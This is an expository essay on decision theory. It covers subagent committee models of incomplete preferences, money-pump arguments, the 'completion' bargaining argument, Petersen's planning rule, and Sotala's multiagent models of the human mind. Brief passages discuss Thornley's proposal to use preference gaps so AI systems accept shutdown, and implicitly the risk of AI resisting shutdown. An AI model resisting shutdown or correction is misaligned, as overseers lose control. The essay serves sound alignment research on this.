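# Subagent models of the mind, and whether incoherent preferences are stable or mistaken

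## How can a person lack a preference without making a mistake?

A subagent model describes a person, or any other system that makes choices, as a group of parts with their own goals. The usual model in economics and decision theory instead represents the whole person by a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Many people's choices don't fit any utility function. For example, someone may want both a demanding career and a quiet life, refuse to swap either for the other, and be unable to name a price that would make the swap attractive.

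The case for treating a missing preference as a defect rests on coherence theorems, according to which an agent either behaves as if it maximised a utility function or throws away something it values. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that some agents have no utility function yet waste nothing, and that they behave like a committee whose members each hold a veto. In 2023 he changed his mind about whether such a committee would last, but the later dispute is hard to follow without the 2019 argument.

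### Gaps and ties

Wentworth's example is an agent choosing among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either alone. It keeps whichever it has when offered a trade between mushroom and pepperoni.

No utility function reproduces this. If pepperoni had the higher utility, the agent would trade mushroom for it, and if mushroom had the higher utility, the agent would make the opposite trade. It does neither. If the utilities were equal, the agent would be indifferent, so it would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free, and adding a penny to either option would make it choose that one. The pizza agent instead has a preference gap, which means that it neither ranks one option above the other nor considers them equally good, so slightly improving one does not settle the choice. Preferences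 with such gaps are called incomplete.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out that relabelling all of an ordinary utility maximiser's ties as gaps would not change its vulnerability to exploitation. He therefore makes insensitivity to small changes, such as a penny, part of the definition of a gap. Someone has a gap between an apple and an orange only if a slightly worse apple, or a slightly worse orange, would still leave the pair unranked.

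Economists have long questioned completeness, the assumption that every pair of options is either ranked or tied. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's view that, among the axioms of utility theory, completeness "is perhaps the most questionable", both as a description of people's preferences and as an ideal for them.

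There is little evidence on how often real people have gaps, partly because most experiments force a choice. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus drawn from six pairs of gift cards and let them pick as many pairs per menu as they liked, with a cash penalty for going back on a pick later. A complete ranking explained the choices of 100 people once at most 15 of each person's 50 choices were deleted, and 83 of those 100 people had at least one tie. Some of these ties may be gaps, because everyone had to pick something, and a person with a gap between two pairs of cards might well pick both. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, let one group of subjects pay a small cost to put off choosing. A model with incomplete preferences explained that group's behaviour better than a complete ranking did.

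### Why a cycle loses money

In an example from Gustafsson, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and between those she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers three lumps to one, two to three, and one to two. Preferences like these, where someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, are called cyclic.

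If she starts with one lump, she will pay a penny to swap it for three, a penny to swap three for two, and a penny to swap two for one. She then has the cup she began with, is three pennies poorer, and would still pay to repeat the trades. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

The obvious reply is that she could see this coming. If she knows about all three offers, she knows she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would eventually leave her with one lump and less money. She likes that less than the three lumps she already has, so she stops after the first trade, which she wanted to make.

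Gustafsson accepts the reply and rearranges the offers. She again starts with one lump. The exploiter first invites her to pay a penny to keep it and be left alone. If she refuses, he will offer two lumps for her one, and if she refuses that, three lumps for her one. She reasons backwards. She would accept three lumps at the last offer, so at the second she would really be choosing between two lumps and three, and would take two. Her first choice is therefore between two lumps and one lump less a penny. She prefers one lump to two by more than a penny, so her foresight leads her to pay for a cup she could have kept for nothing.

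The pizza agent never enters the cycle of trades, since it will not pay to swap mushroom for pepperoni. But an agent that treated unranked options as interchangeable could trade its mushroom pizza for pepperoni, and then trade the pepperoni for a slightly smaller mushroom pizza. Neither trade gives it something it ranks lower than what it gave up, yet it ends up with a worse pizza than it started with. This is a dominated strategy, a plan whose result the agent likes less than the result of another plan it could have followed. The pizza agent avoids this because it turns down trades between unranked options.

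Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, makes the general case that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid harm by keeping the status quo unless someone offers them an unambiguous improvement. On this view, the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, is a consequence of rationality. *Choices without preferences* (2025) makes a similar argument in psychology, attributing the effect to caution in acting on one's preferences, whereas psychologists have usually blamed an exaggerated dislike of losses. Caution and dislike of losses would both make people reluctant to swap, so reluctance alone is weak evidence of a gap.

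Gustafsson does not think staying put is a sufficient defence. He constructs a longer sequence of offers in which an agent with a gap, reasoning backwards, pays at the outset for something it could have kept. The argument works only if the agent plans as though it might choose either of two unranked options whenever it meets them. An agent that could rely on itself to keep what it has would refuse every offer and lose nothing. Gustafsson rules out this reliance by appeal to a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that the rational status of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. On this principle, having mushroom cannot make it a mistake to take pepperoni, so the agent's tendency to keep what it has is a habit that rationality does not require. Anyone who thinks a reliable habit is a good basis for predicting one's own behaviour will find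 the pump against gaps much less convincing than the pump against cycles.

### What the argument defends

"Incoherent" covers several quite different complaints about a person's choices:

- Cyclic preferences, like the coffee drinker's.
- Preference gaps, like the one between mushroom and pepperoni.
- Path-dependent preferences, which differ according to how the agent reached its present situation.
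- Answers that change with the wording of a question, as when a patient accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate and refuses one with a 10% death rate.
- Acting against one's own judgement, as when a smoker lights a cigarette while believing, at that moment, that it would be better not to.

Wentworth's argument defends gaps and path dependence. It defends nothing else on the list. Cycles it condemns, for the usual reason.

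Answers that shift with wording need a separate defence. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial one, objecting that the traditional principles of coherence assume the context of a choice carries no relevant information. A doctor who chooses to mention survival may be conveying something by it. The smoker doesn't fit the model of a committee with vetoes, which would never light the cigarette if one member cared about lungs and had a say. One reader's comment under *Why Subagents?* suggests a different model, in which people who behave this way look more like a tug-of-war between groups of subagents pulling for control.

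### From a set of preferences to a committee

Wentworth's result can be derived by drawing each option as a point, with arrows from worse options to better ones. The agent prefers B to A exactly when a path of arrows leads from A to B. If there are no cycles, these preferences form a partial order. An agent that prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A, and no option is preferred to itself. Some pairs may have no path in either direction, in which case the agent prefers neither option to the other.

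A finite partial order can always be arranged in a single line with every arrow pointing forward. The pizzas can go in the order cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both or in the order cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. Each line is a complete ranking that preserves all the agent's preferences but adds one the agent lacks, between mushroom and pepperoni.

We can recover the original preferences by using several lines at once and keeping only the comparisons that hold in all of them. If mushroom and pepperoni are unranked, adding an arrow from mushroom to pepperoni cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would need a path from pepperoni back to mushroom, and that path would already rank the pair. So some line puts pepperoni higher, and by the same reasoning another puts mushroom higher. If we include both kinds of line for every unranked pair, no invented preference holds in all of them, and only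 the original preferences remain.

Now treat each line as the utility function of one subagent, a part of the larger system that can usefully be described as having goals of its own. Together they form a unanimous committee, which accepts a change only if no member loses by it. The smallest number of members that will do the job is the order dimension of the preferences. For the pizzas it is two:

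| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Moving from cheese (0,0) to mushroom (1,2) raises both scores, so it passes. Moving from mushroom (1,2) to pepperoni (2,1) lowers the mushroom member's score by a point, so she blocks it. The pepperoni member blocks the reverse. Both members would accept a move from either pizza to one with both toppings (3,3). A single member could not produce this pattern, because her scores would have to put mushroom above pepperoni, below it, or level with it. A small improvement to the mushroom pizza doesn't remove the block. If its scores rise to (1.1, 2.1), the pepperoni member still refuses to switch from pepperoni, because her score would fall from 2 to 1.1.

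Wentworth notes that the committee may need infinitely many members if there are infinitely many options. It could also be awkwardly large when the options are finite. Someone who wants each of a hundred separate things, and will not give up any of them for any other, needs a committee of only a hundred members even though there are 2^100 possible outcomes, which seems tolerable. But the construction does not guarantee such a small committee in general, and whether human preferences are orderly enough to keep it small is an empirical question.

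The difficulty is more serious when the agent holds neither option. If the pizza agent is eating plain cheese and is offered a free choice of mushroom or pepperoni, the committee approves both changes, and its rule doesn't select between them. Wentworth conceded this when a reader raised it, and answered that the choice depends on internal details that the preferences leave out. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler also acknowledges that agents without a preference must still choose, and suggests that they may fall back on custom or on the option with the least bad worst case. The committee model therefore explains which trades an agent refuses, but only partly explains what the agent does. It also needs to specify what counts as already having the mushroom pizza, such as whether it is enough that the waiter is walking over with it.

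### How much of this is about subagents?

A group can lack a preference without making a mistake mainly because each member has a veto. If the members decided by majority instead, their collective preferences could be cyclic even though each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one member ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Someone could then drain the group's money by offering trades around this cycle, since a majority would pay a little for each one.

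Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, study decision-makers that consist of distinct individuals and so routinely violate transitivity (the rule that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C). Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, proves a similar result. The representation uses a collection of groups of utility functions, and one option counts as at least as good as another when every group contains at least one function that ranks it at least as high. If the groups are all the possible pairs out of three functions, this is majority rule, which can produce cycles. Cyclic preferences can therefore also be represented by committees. Knowing that a system has subagents is little help in judging whether it wastes resources without also knowing how the subagents settle disagreements. Wentworth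 granted this and added that structures that don't look like committees, such as markets, can have the same effect as a veto.

Behaving like a committee also doesn't show that a system is built as one. Different committees can produce identical behaviour. In Wentworth's version, each member cares only about its own topping, which gives scores of (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in place of those in the table but yields the same refusals. Adding a third member whose scores are the average of the other two changes nothing either, because its score never falls unless one of theirs does. The agent's choices therefore cannot reveal how many parts it has. Wentworth conjectured that committee-like behaviour should usually come from committee-like construction, because natural selection can rearrange a set of subagents without producing wasteful cycles, whereas most changes to other designs would produce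 them. That is a reason to look for the parts (he guessed that a brain scan would turn up several), but it doesn't establish that they exist.

### Hidden state

Representing path-dependent preferences also requires a hidden state, which is a variable inside the system that affects its choices but that an observer doesn't see. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences contradict each other if they are described only as preferences between two cities. Including the route, which is the hidden state here, splits each city in two and removes the contradiction. New York-from-Washington then ranks above Boston-from-Washington, and Boston-from-Philadelphia ranks above New York-from-Philadelphia, so there is no cycle. An observer sees only "New York" in both cases.

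The traveller cannot get from New York-from-Washington to New York-from-Philadelphia, because she cannot change where she came from. No choice she makes could therefore show a preference between them. Splitting states by where she came from creates gaps in her preferences, so Wentworth needed a theory of gaps before he could deal with path dependence.

His main real-world example is a financial market, where the hidden variable is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Suppose one trader likes safe bonds and another likes risky shares. Prices may return to where they were last year, but if the second trader has grown rich since then, the market as a whole will hold different assets at those prices. Each trader has a veto over changes to her own holdings. If someone offers the market $5,000 for five Apple shares, it accepts if there is some way to collect the shares and divide the money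 that leaves no trader worse off. There may be many such ways, and each leaves a different distribution of wealth, which then affects what the market accepts next. The traders will never hand wealth to one another for no return, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another.

Wentworth states flatly that a market has no utility function in general, and he attributes the idea to economists, who call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. The informal argument is persuasive, but readers who later searched the economics literature for a general proof found only a result excluding utility functions of one restricted form. A bounty for a general proof produced none.

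State-splitting also risks excusing too many preferences. If every difference in history counts as a different state, no state ever recurs, and the coffee drinker makes no mistake, because one lump after three trades is a different outcome from one lump before them. Gustafsson warns that without limits on how finely one describes outcomes, any sequence of choices becomes compatible with rationality. He would separate two outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference. Wentworth instead counted as internal only those variables that the system cannot choose between or trade. By that test, a market's distribution of wealth is internal, but the coffee drinker's lost pennies are not, because she trades them. This boundary seems workable for markets but is harder to apply to people, who can often choose indirectly what sort of history to have.

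### Lotteries

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows what it will get. Wentworth conjectured that the result also holds under uncertainty, with a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers who weigh outcomes by their probabilities and update on evidence. He called the question "a wide-open problem".

Part of it already had an answer. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which appeared in a journal in 2004, studied preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. They dropped completeness and kept the other standard axioms. Transitivity stays. So does independence: an agent that prefers lottery p to lottery q must also prefer a mixture of p with some third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r. Continuity stays as well, so that a preference which holds all the way along two converging sequences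 of lotteries also holds, at least weakly, at their limits. From these they proved that there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average of u weighted by the probabilities in p. This is the unanimous committee again, with each member now judging by expected utility.

With lotteries, the sizes of the pizza scores matter as well as their order. A coin-flip between cheese and both toppings is worth (1.5, 1.5), which the committee cannot rank against mushroom at (1,2) or pepperoni at (2,1). Once the chance of both toppings rises above two-thirds, every member prefers the gamble to either single topping. At 70%, for example, it is worth (2.1, 2.1). A coin-flip between mushroom and pepperoni is also worth (1.5, 1.5), so the committee is truly indifferent between the two coin-flips, even though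 it cannot rank mushroom against pepperoni.

Dubra and colleagues' proof requires the set of outcomes to be a compact metric space, a technical condition that every finite set meets. They left open whether the result holds for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti showed that it holds if the set is finite or countably infinite, and that it can fail if the set is any larger. Duarte has since extended the approach to agents whose probabilities also have to be inferred from their preferences. This lets members of the family differ in their beliefs as well as in their evaluations, but it requires stronger assumptions.

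None of this addresses path dependence, because Dubra and colleagues start from one fixed preference relation, with no sequence of trades and no internal state that changes along the way. Extending the theorem to lotteries over Wentworth's split states would require independence to govern comparisons that the agent can never face, since nobody can offer a market a coin flip between two distributions of its own wealth. Wentworth derived his committee from the premise that the agent wastes nothing, whereas Dubra and colleagues assume their axioms and work out what follows. Their theorem therefore does not prove what his conjecture needs, which is that an agent with hidden state, acting under uncertainty, must either satisfy something like those axioms or lose by its own preferences.

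## Would the subagents bargain until a single ranking is left?

In the 2019 argument, the committee's members can accept or veto each trade as it arrives, but cannot make deals with one another. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell drop this restriction and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that members who keep blocking each other's trades could all do better by giving up some of their vetoes in advance, and would have reason to continue making such agreements until the committee behaved like a single utility maximiser. This process, called completion, fills the gaps in the agent's preferences until it either ranks every pair of options or considers them equal.

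They credit the argument to "Nate", who is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Soares's example, Alice and Bob form a market for peppers and mushrooms. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so neither trade happens. If they accepted both, Bob would be back where he started and Alice would have two extra peppers, one of which she could give to Bob. Soares thinks competent traders would find a way to get those peppers.

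### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell imagine that they have to share a pizza. When someone offers them a different one, they switch only if both prefer it. Their utilities are:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. So John offers to stop vetoing the first switch if David will stop vetoing the second.

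Suppose, for illustration, that over 100 evenings they would end up with mushroom 40 times, anchovy 20 times and pepperoni 40 times. Without John's veto, 10 of the mushroom evenings would become anchovy evenings, and without David's, all 20 of the original anchovy evenings would become pepperoni evenings.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
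| No contract | 40 | 20 | 40 | 220 | 180 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 30 | 30 | 40 | 210 | 200 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 30 | 10 | 60 | 250 | 180 |
| John gives his up, David flips a coin | 30 | 20 | 50 | 230 | 190 |

If both simply gave up their vetoes, John would get the whole gain, and with a few more pepperoni offers the deal would leave David worse off. A single coin flip when they sign prevents this. On average, it leaves the number of anchovy evenings at 20 and turns ten mushroom evenings into pepperoni evenings. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both would gain whatever their exact scores.

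The trick needs three options: A (mushroom), a better option B (pepperoni), and an option C (anchovy) that the agent doesn't rank against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this strong incompleteness. The contract makes the agent accept C in place of A with one probability, and B in place of C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it rarer, so the members can balance the two to shift from A to B while leaving C as common as before.

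Preferences without such a trio already fit a utility function. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. Then it has none between X and Z either, since otherwise X, Y and Z would form such a trio. The options therefore fall into groups, and the agent has no preference between members of the same group. Similar reasoning shows that if it prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it prefers every member of the first group to every member of the second. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility maximisers are stable, because the members of any other committee still have a contract they would sign.

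The four pizzas in the 2019 example contain no such trio, because mushroom and pepperoni are the only unranked pair. Wentworth and Lorell allow a utility maximiser to refuse swaps between options of equal utility, so by their standard that agent has a utility function in which mushroom and pepperoni are tied. The new argument applies to the agent only if the menu also includes something like a slightly better mushroom pizza that the agent still wouldn't rank against pepperoni.

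### What the members must be able to do

The contract has to be binding. If the coin lands so that David keeps his veto, John can expect 210 instead of the 220 he would have had without a contract, so he would take back his own veto if he could. Two people can sign an enforceable contract, but it is much less obvious that parts of a human mind can make one.

They also have to agree on the odds. With these numbers, both John and David gain from any contract in which David gives up his veto with a probability between one quarter and one. John would like the probability to be near one, and David would like it near one quarter. Soares accepts that the utilities alone don't determine the odds, and that the members also need some idea of what each considers fair. If the bargaining breaks down, the preference gaps may stay.

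There may also be no odds that suit both men if they expect different offers, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might still make a deal possible.

Their strangest assumption is that the members think ahead when they sign the contract, but compare only the pizza they have with the pizza on offer when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd. They suggest that it suits a system whose preferences were shaped beforehand by a designer or by evolution. They also suggest that members who always thought ahead would need a contract covering whole policies.

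They argue that if real markets have no utility function, as most economists hold, traders are leaving gains unclaimed, and somebody could get rich by designing contracts to capture them. Soares's claim is narrower than this may suggest, since he accepts that many existing systems pass up sure gains. He doesn't expect a pancreas and a thalamus, for example, to start trading energy.

### Planning ahead without a contract

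Wentworth and Lorell wrote up their argument because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using preference gaps to design AI systems that accept being shut down. Thornley rejects the debate's premise that coherence theorems exist. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that preferences over lotteries fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It has nothing to do with waste. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses only with further assumptions about how the agent plans.

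Thornley proposes instead a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. He extends the rule to future options, so the agent also never settles for something it likes less than an option it could still reach.

Suppose John and David have mushroom, and know they can swap it for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. If they veto every trade across a gap, they keep the mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. This is a dominated strategy, and Thornley and Wentworth agree that the 2019 committee can therefore waste something after all. Under Thornley's rule, the pair compare whole sequences of trades and rule out any that ends in mushroom. They swap the mushroom for anchovy, and then either keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni. They avoid the loss without acquiring a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

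Thornley adds that an agent that foresees its trades can follow the rule and lose nothing, while one that doesn't foresee them won't notice what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He grants that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but such a designer could also make the agent far-sighted.

Wentworth replied that foresight is not enough, because the agent also has to know which offers will come. John and David may have to decide about the anchovy without knowing whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth also suspected that the small decision trees in these examples make such rules look better than they are, because leaving out most possible trades implicitly treats them as having no chance of happening.

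Thornley answers by treating the uncertain choice as a lottery. He imagines someone who cares about love and money and weighs them imprecisely, giving love a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and money the rest. She prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at both ends of that range.

| Option | Love | Money | Score with love at 0.4 | Score with love at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
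| A+: accountant with a raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B: musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% chance of A+, 90% chance of B | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |

She prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Suppose that if she gives up A for B, there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer her A+, and a 20% chance that she would accept. Giving up A then means taking the lottery in the last row. (Thornley's post misprints the lottery's money score as 0.11, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The lottery scores lower than A if love has a weight of 0.4 and higher if it has a weight of 0.6, so she has no preference between them. If she keeps A, she is therefore not choosing something she likes less than the lottery.

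One reader objected that she could do better with a different plan: take B, and always accept A+ if the offer comes. Half the time she would end up with A+, which beats A, and the rest of the time with B, which she doesn't rank below A. But this reasoning counts unranked outcomes as neutral, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, show that doing so produces cycles. They use three gambles over three equally likely states:

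| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble gives her a better outcome than the second in state 1, and she ranks neither outcome above the other in the remaining states. If those states count as neutral, she must prefer the first gamble to the second. By the same reasoning, she must prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, although all three give her the same chances of the same outcomes.

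Francis and Gustafsson also defend a principle that helps Wentworth and Lorell. Suppose a coin flip will make someone a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. She can exchange it for a flip that makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar either way. However the coin lands, she won't prefer the new outcome to the one she gave up. But the new flip gives her the same chance of each career, plus a dollar, and Francis and Gustafsson argue that she is rationally required to prefer it.

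The pizza contract has the same structure. In the illustrative numbers, it turns some mushroom evenings into anchovy evenings and some anchovy evenings into pepperoni evenings, but it never turns a mushroom evening directly into a pepperoni evening. The pair don't rank either of the changes it makes as an improvement. They gain only because pepperoni becomes more likely overall and mushroom less likely. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, an agent with gaps in its preferences has reason to want that gain, but it could get it by adopting a suitable plan, without changing its preferences.

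### Does following a plan fill the gaps?

Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), turned this kind of planning into a precise rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent discards every plan it likes less than another plan still open to it, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It then discards any surviving plan that was worse than another surviving plan at an earlier step. It may follow any remaining plan.

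Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with a dominated plan. The result holds under uncertainty. If the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, the result holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The rule never requires the agent to choose something it likes less. It also works for decision trees of any finite size, which is a good answer to Wentworth's complaint about small ones.

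Losing nothing would achieve little if the agent gradually came to behave as though its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent has considered all the possibilities in advance, and illustrates it with a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

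The argument is harder to make when the agent meets possibilities it had never considered. For decisions without chance events, Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if these surprises bring no new options. If they do, some trammelling can occur, but it is limited. He sorts the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many decisions the agent faces, its choice will remain arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

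This limit applies only if comparability is transitive, and in the careers example it isn't. A large enough salary would make accountancy better than music at both ends of the range. She could then compare the high-paid job with both ordinary accountancy and music, but still couldn't compare those two with each other. The guarantee therefore covers only gaps that no improvement can close. Thornley wants gaps of this kind for AI shutdown, but few human gaps are like this.

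Wentworth made a more basic objection in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the first step. Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. An agent choosing among A, A+ and B will take either A+ or B. If A+ and B are tied, then when the options are A+, B and B+, a slightly better version of B, the agent will always choose B+. If there is a gap between A+ and B instead, it might still take A+.

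Petersen is right that the agent still has a gap in this sense. But Wentworth cares about what the agent does, and an observer may never see the gap if the agent commits to one plan for everything it will ever do. They nearly agreed that the open question is whether a capable agent's behaviour would still show gaps in a rich environment. Petersen's theorems are relevant to that question but don't settle it.

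### Is it rational to stick to the plan?

The most careful argument that gaps are irrational is the pump against them in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which works as follows. Someone has an apple, has a gap between apples and oranges that a couple of pennies won't close, and knows that four offers are coming:

1. Pay a penny to keep the apple and end the bargaining.
2. Pay two pennies to do the same.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
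4. Swap the apple and a penny for an orange.

She gets each offer only if she refuses the one before, and she might accept or refuse the last one. So if she refuses the third, she might pay a penny for an orange she could have had for nothing, and at best she ends up with the apple, which she doesn't prefer to the orange. She would therefore accept the third offer. That makes the second offer a choice between the apple less two pennies and the orange, and again she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she might end up with the apple less two pennies, and she can't get anything she prefers to the apple less one penny. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays the penny, although she could have kept the apple for free.

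This argument depends on Gustafsson's precautionary principle. The principle requires her to avoid a later choice in which she might do worse than she could do now, if that choice could not lead to anything she would prefer. She would not need this precaution if she could rely on herself to keep the apple.

Gustafsson concedes that his argument would fail if rationality required people to follow a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it, but he denies that rationality requires this. The agent's original reason for not planning to pay a penny for an orange was that she could have had one for nothing. That reason no longer applies by the fourth offer, so he sees nothing irrational in paying.

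Someone with cyclic preferences would sometimes have to choose what she likes less to keep to her plan. Someone with gaps in her preferences never has to, because her plan only decides between options that she doesn't rank. Thornley also points out that anyone predicting what an advanced AI will do needs to know only whether it can stick to a plan, and clearly it could. Gustafsson's argument may show that rationality doesn't protect an agent with gaps, but it doesn't show that the agent will lose anything.

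### Is a gap a loss?

In the pizza example, John and David have separate preferences and each does worse without a contract, so each has a reason to sign. It is much less clear that a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences is missing anything. If it can plan across all the trades it might face, it can get the gains that the contract would have brought, and filling the gaps would add nothing. Petersen stresses that his results concern one agent with one set of incomplete preferences, and he expects collusion to be the main obstacle to building such an agent out of subagents. Wentworth thinks the two cases should match, so that a single agent would commit itself to whatever its subagents would have agreed on, but says he has never worked through the mathematics.

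The usual evidence for gaps is that a slight improvement to one option often fails to settle a choice. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that this need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably is one only if the person's preferences are complete. That fits Thornley's view that a gap is not in itself a mistake.

But Thornley also admits that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y will resist a change that would make it choose Y. An agent with a gap between them has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for X, since it doesn't now consider X worse than Y. It may therefore be indifferent to completing its preferences, and a small outside pressure could be enough to complete them. This isn't enough for the contract argument, which requires the gap to cause the agent a loss, by its own preferences,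 that it could not recover by planning better.

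## Does the human mind work like such a committee?

Wentworth derived his committee from the logic of trades, without looking at how people's minds work. In *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of essays he began in 2019, Kaj Sotala uses neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation to explain how parts of a mind might compete. His model can account for the smoker who lights a cigarette against his own judgement, which a committee with vetoes cannot. But it is much less tidy than Wentworth's, and it doesn't guarantee that the mind wastes nothing.

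### How a part gets its way

Sotala starts from global workspace theory, which holds that we are conscious of whatever is in the workspace, a network that many brain systems share and that carries one item at a time. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, he designs a toy robot that works this way. Each subagent proposes something for the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast, and subagents that propose the same thing pool their votes. At each step the robot picks one proposal at random, with a probability proportional to its votes. If an intention stays in the workspace for several steps in a row, the robot acts on it.

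The robot also remembers what it was doing just before it got hurt, and feels fear when it meets something similar. Subagents called managers steer it away from situations likely to set off the fear. Others, called firefighters, try to end the fear once it has started, by distraction if necessary. Both are protectors, subagents that block behaviour the system associates with past harm. An ordinary planner looks for the most rewarding action, but it has few votes. Sotala took the terms from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that treats protectors as parts of the patient's mind and tries to find out what they are guarding against.

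A protector doesn't need a majority to obstruct the planner. Suppose an action needs four steps in a row in the workspace. With 90% of the votes behind it, the robot will act after about 5 steps on average. With 60% it will take about 17 steps, and with 30% about 175. The robot keeps turning to other things without ever deciding against the action. Since the subagent that narrates its behaviour can't see who voted for what, the robot may conclude that it is forgetful.

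For people, Sotala replaces the lottery with a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, he imagines a woman eating in a restaurant when two velociraptors come in through the window. Until then, her hunger system has sent the strongest bid to the basal ganglia, so they have inhibited her threat system. Seeing the animals strengthens the threat system's bid until the basal ganglia inhibit the hunger system instead, and she runs. Bids are weighted by what is at stake, and those from protectors get especially heavy weights.

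Neuroscientists have proposed that systems such as hunger and threat compete in this way. Sotala goes further than they do and treats a habit of pleasing people, learned in childhood, as another competitor.

### Eric's protectors

Sotala's main example is Eric, a man who grew up in a home where disagreeing was unsafe. He acquired a protector that makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he agrees to too much and has no time left for himself, but refusing still feels dangerous. So a second protector develops, which keeps him away from people who might ask him for something. Some of them still reach him, so a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Eventually people stop asking him to do anything important.

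Eric's mind adds another layer, although removing the first protector would be simpler. His planner has no direct access to what that protector is guarding against, and waiting for the planner to work it out might be dangerous. Sotala thinks this works tolerably well for most people, who end up with a few minor neuroses. It works badly for people under constant stress, or when circumstances change so much that the old protectors no longer suit the new situation.

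He uses the example to argue that behaviour can look irrational and still be coherent for the system as a whole. By coherence he means that someone who learns of a better strategy will switch to it. If a heavily weighted protector predicts that a new strategy will lead to disaster, the system does not consider that strategy better, so it has no reason to switch. Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, is then a disagreement between subagents. When the smoker says it would be better not to light the cigarette, he is reporting the opinion of the subagents that were overruled.

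Sotala adds that the losing side often has weaker evidence. Someone who eats unhealthy food knows from experience that it tastes good, but has only read that it may harm him decades later. He thinks people can drop even an old habit quickly when the alternative is plainly better.

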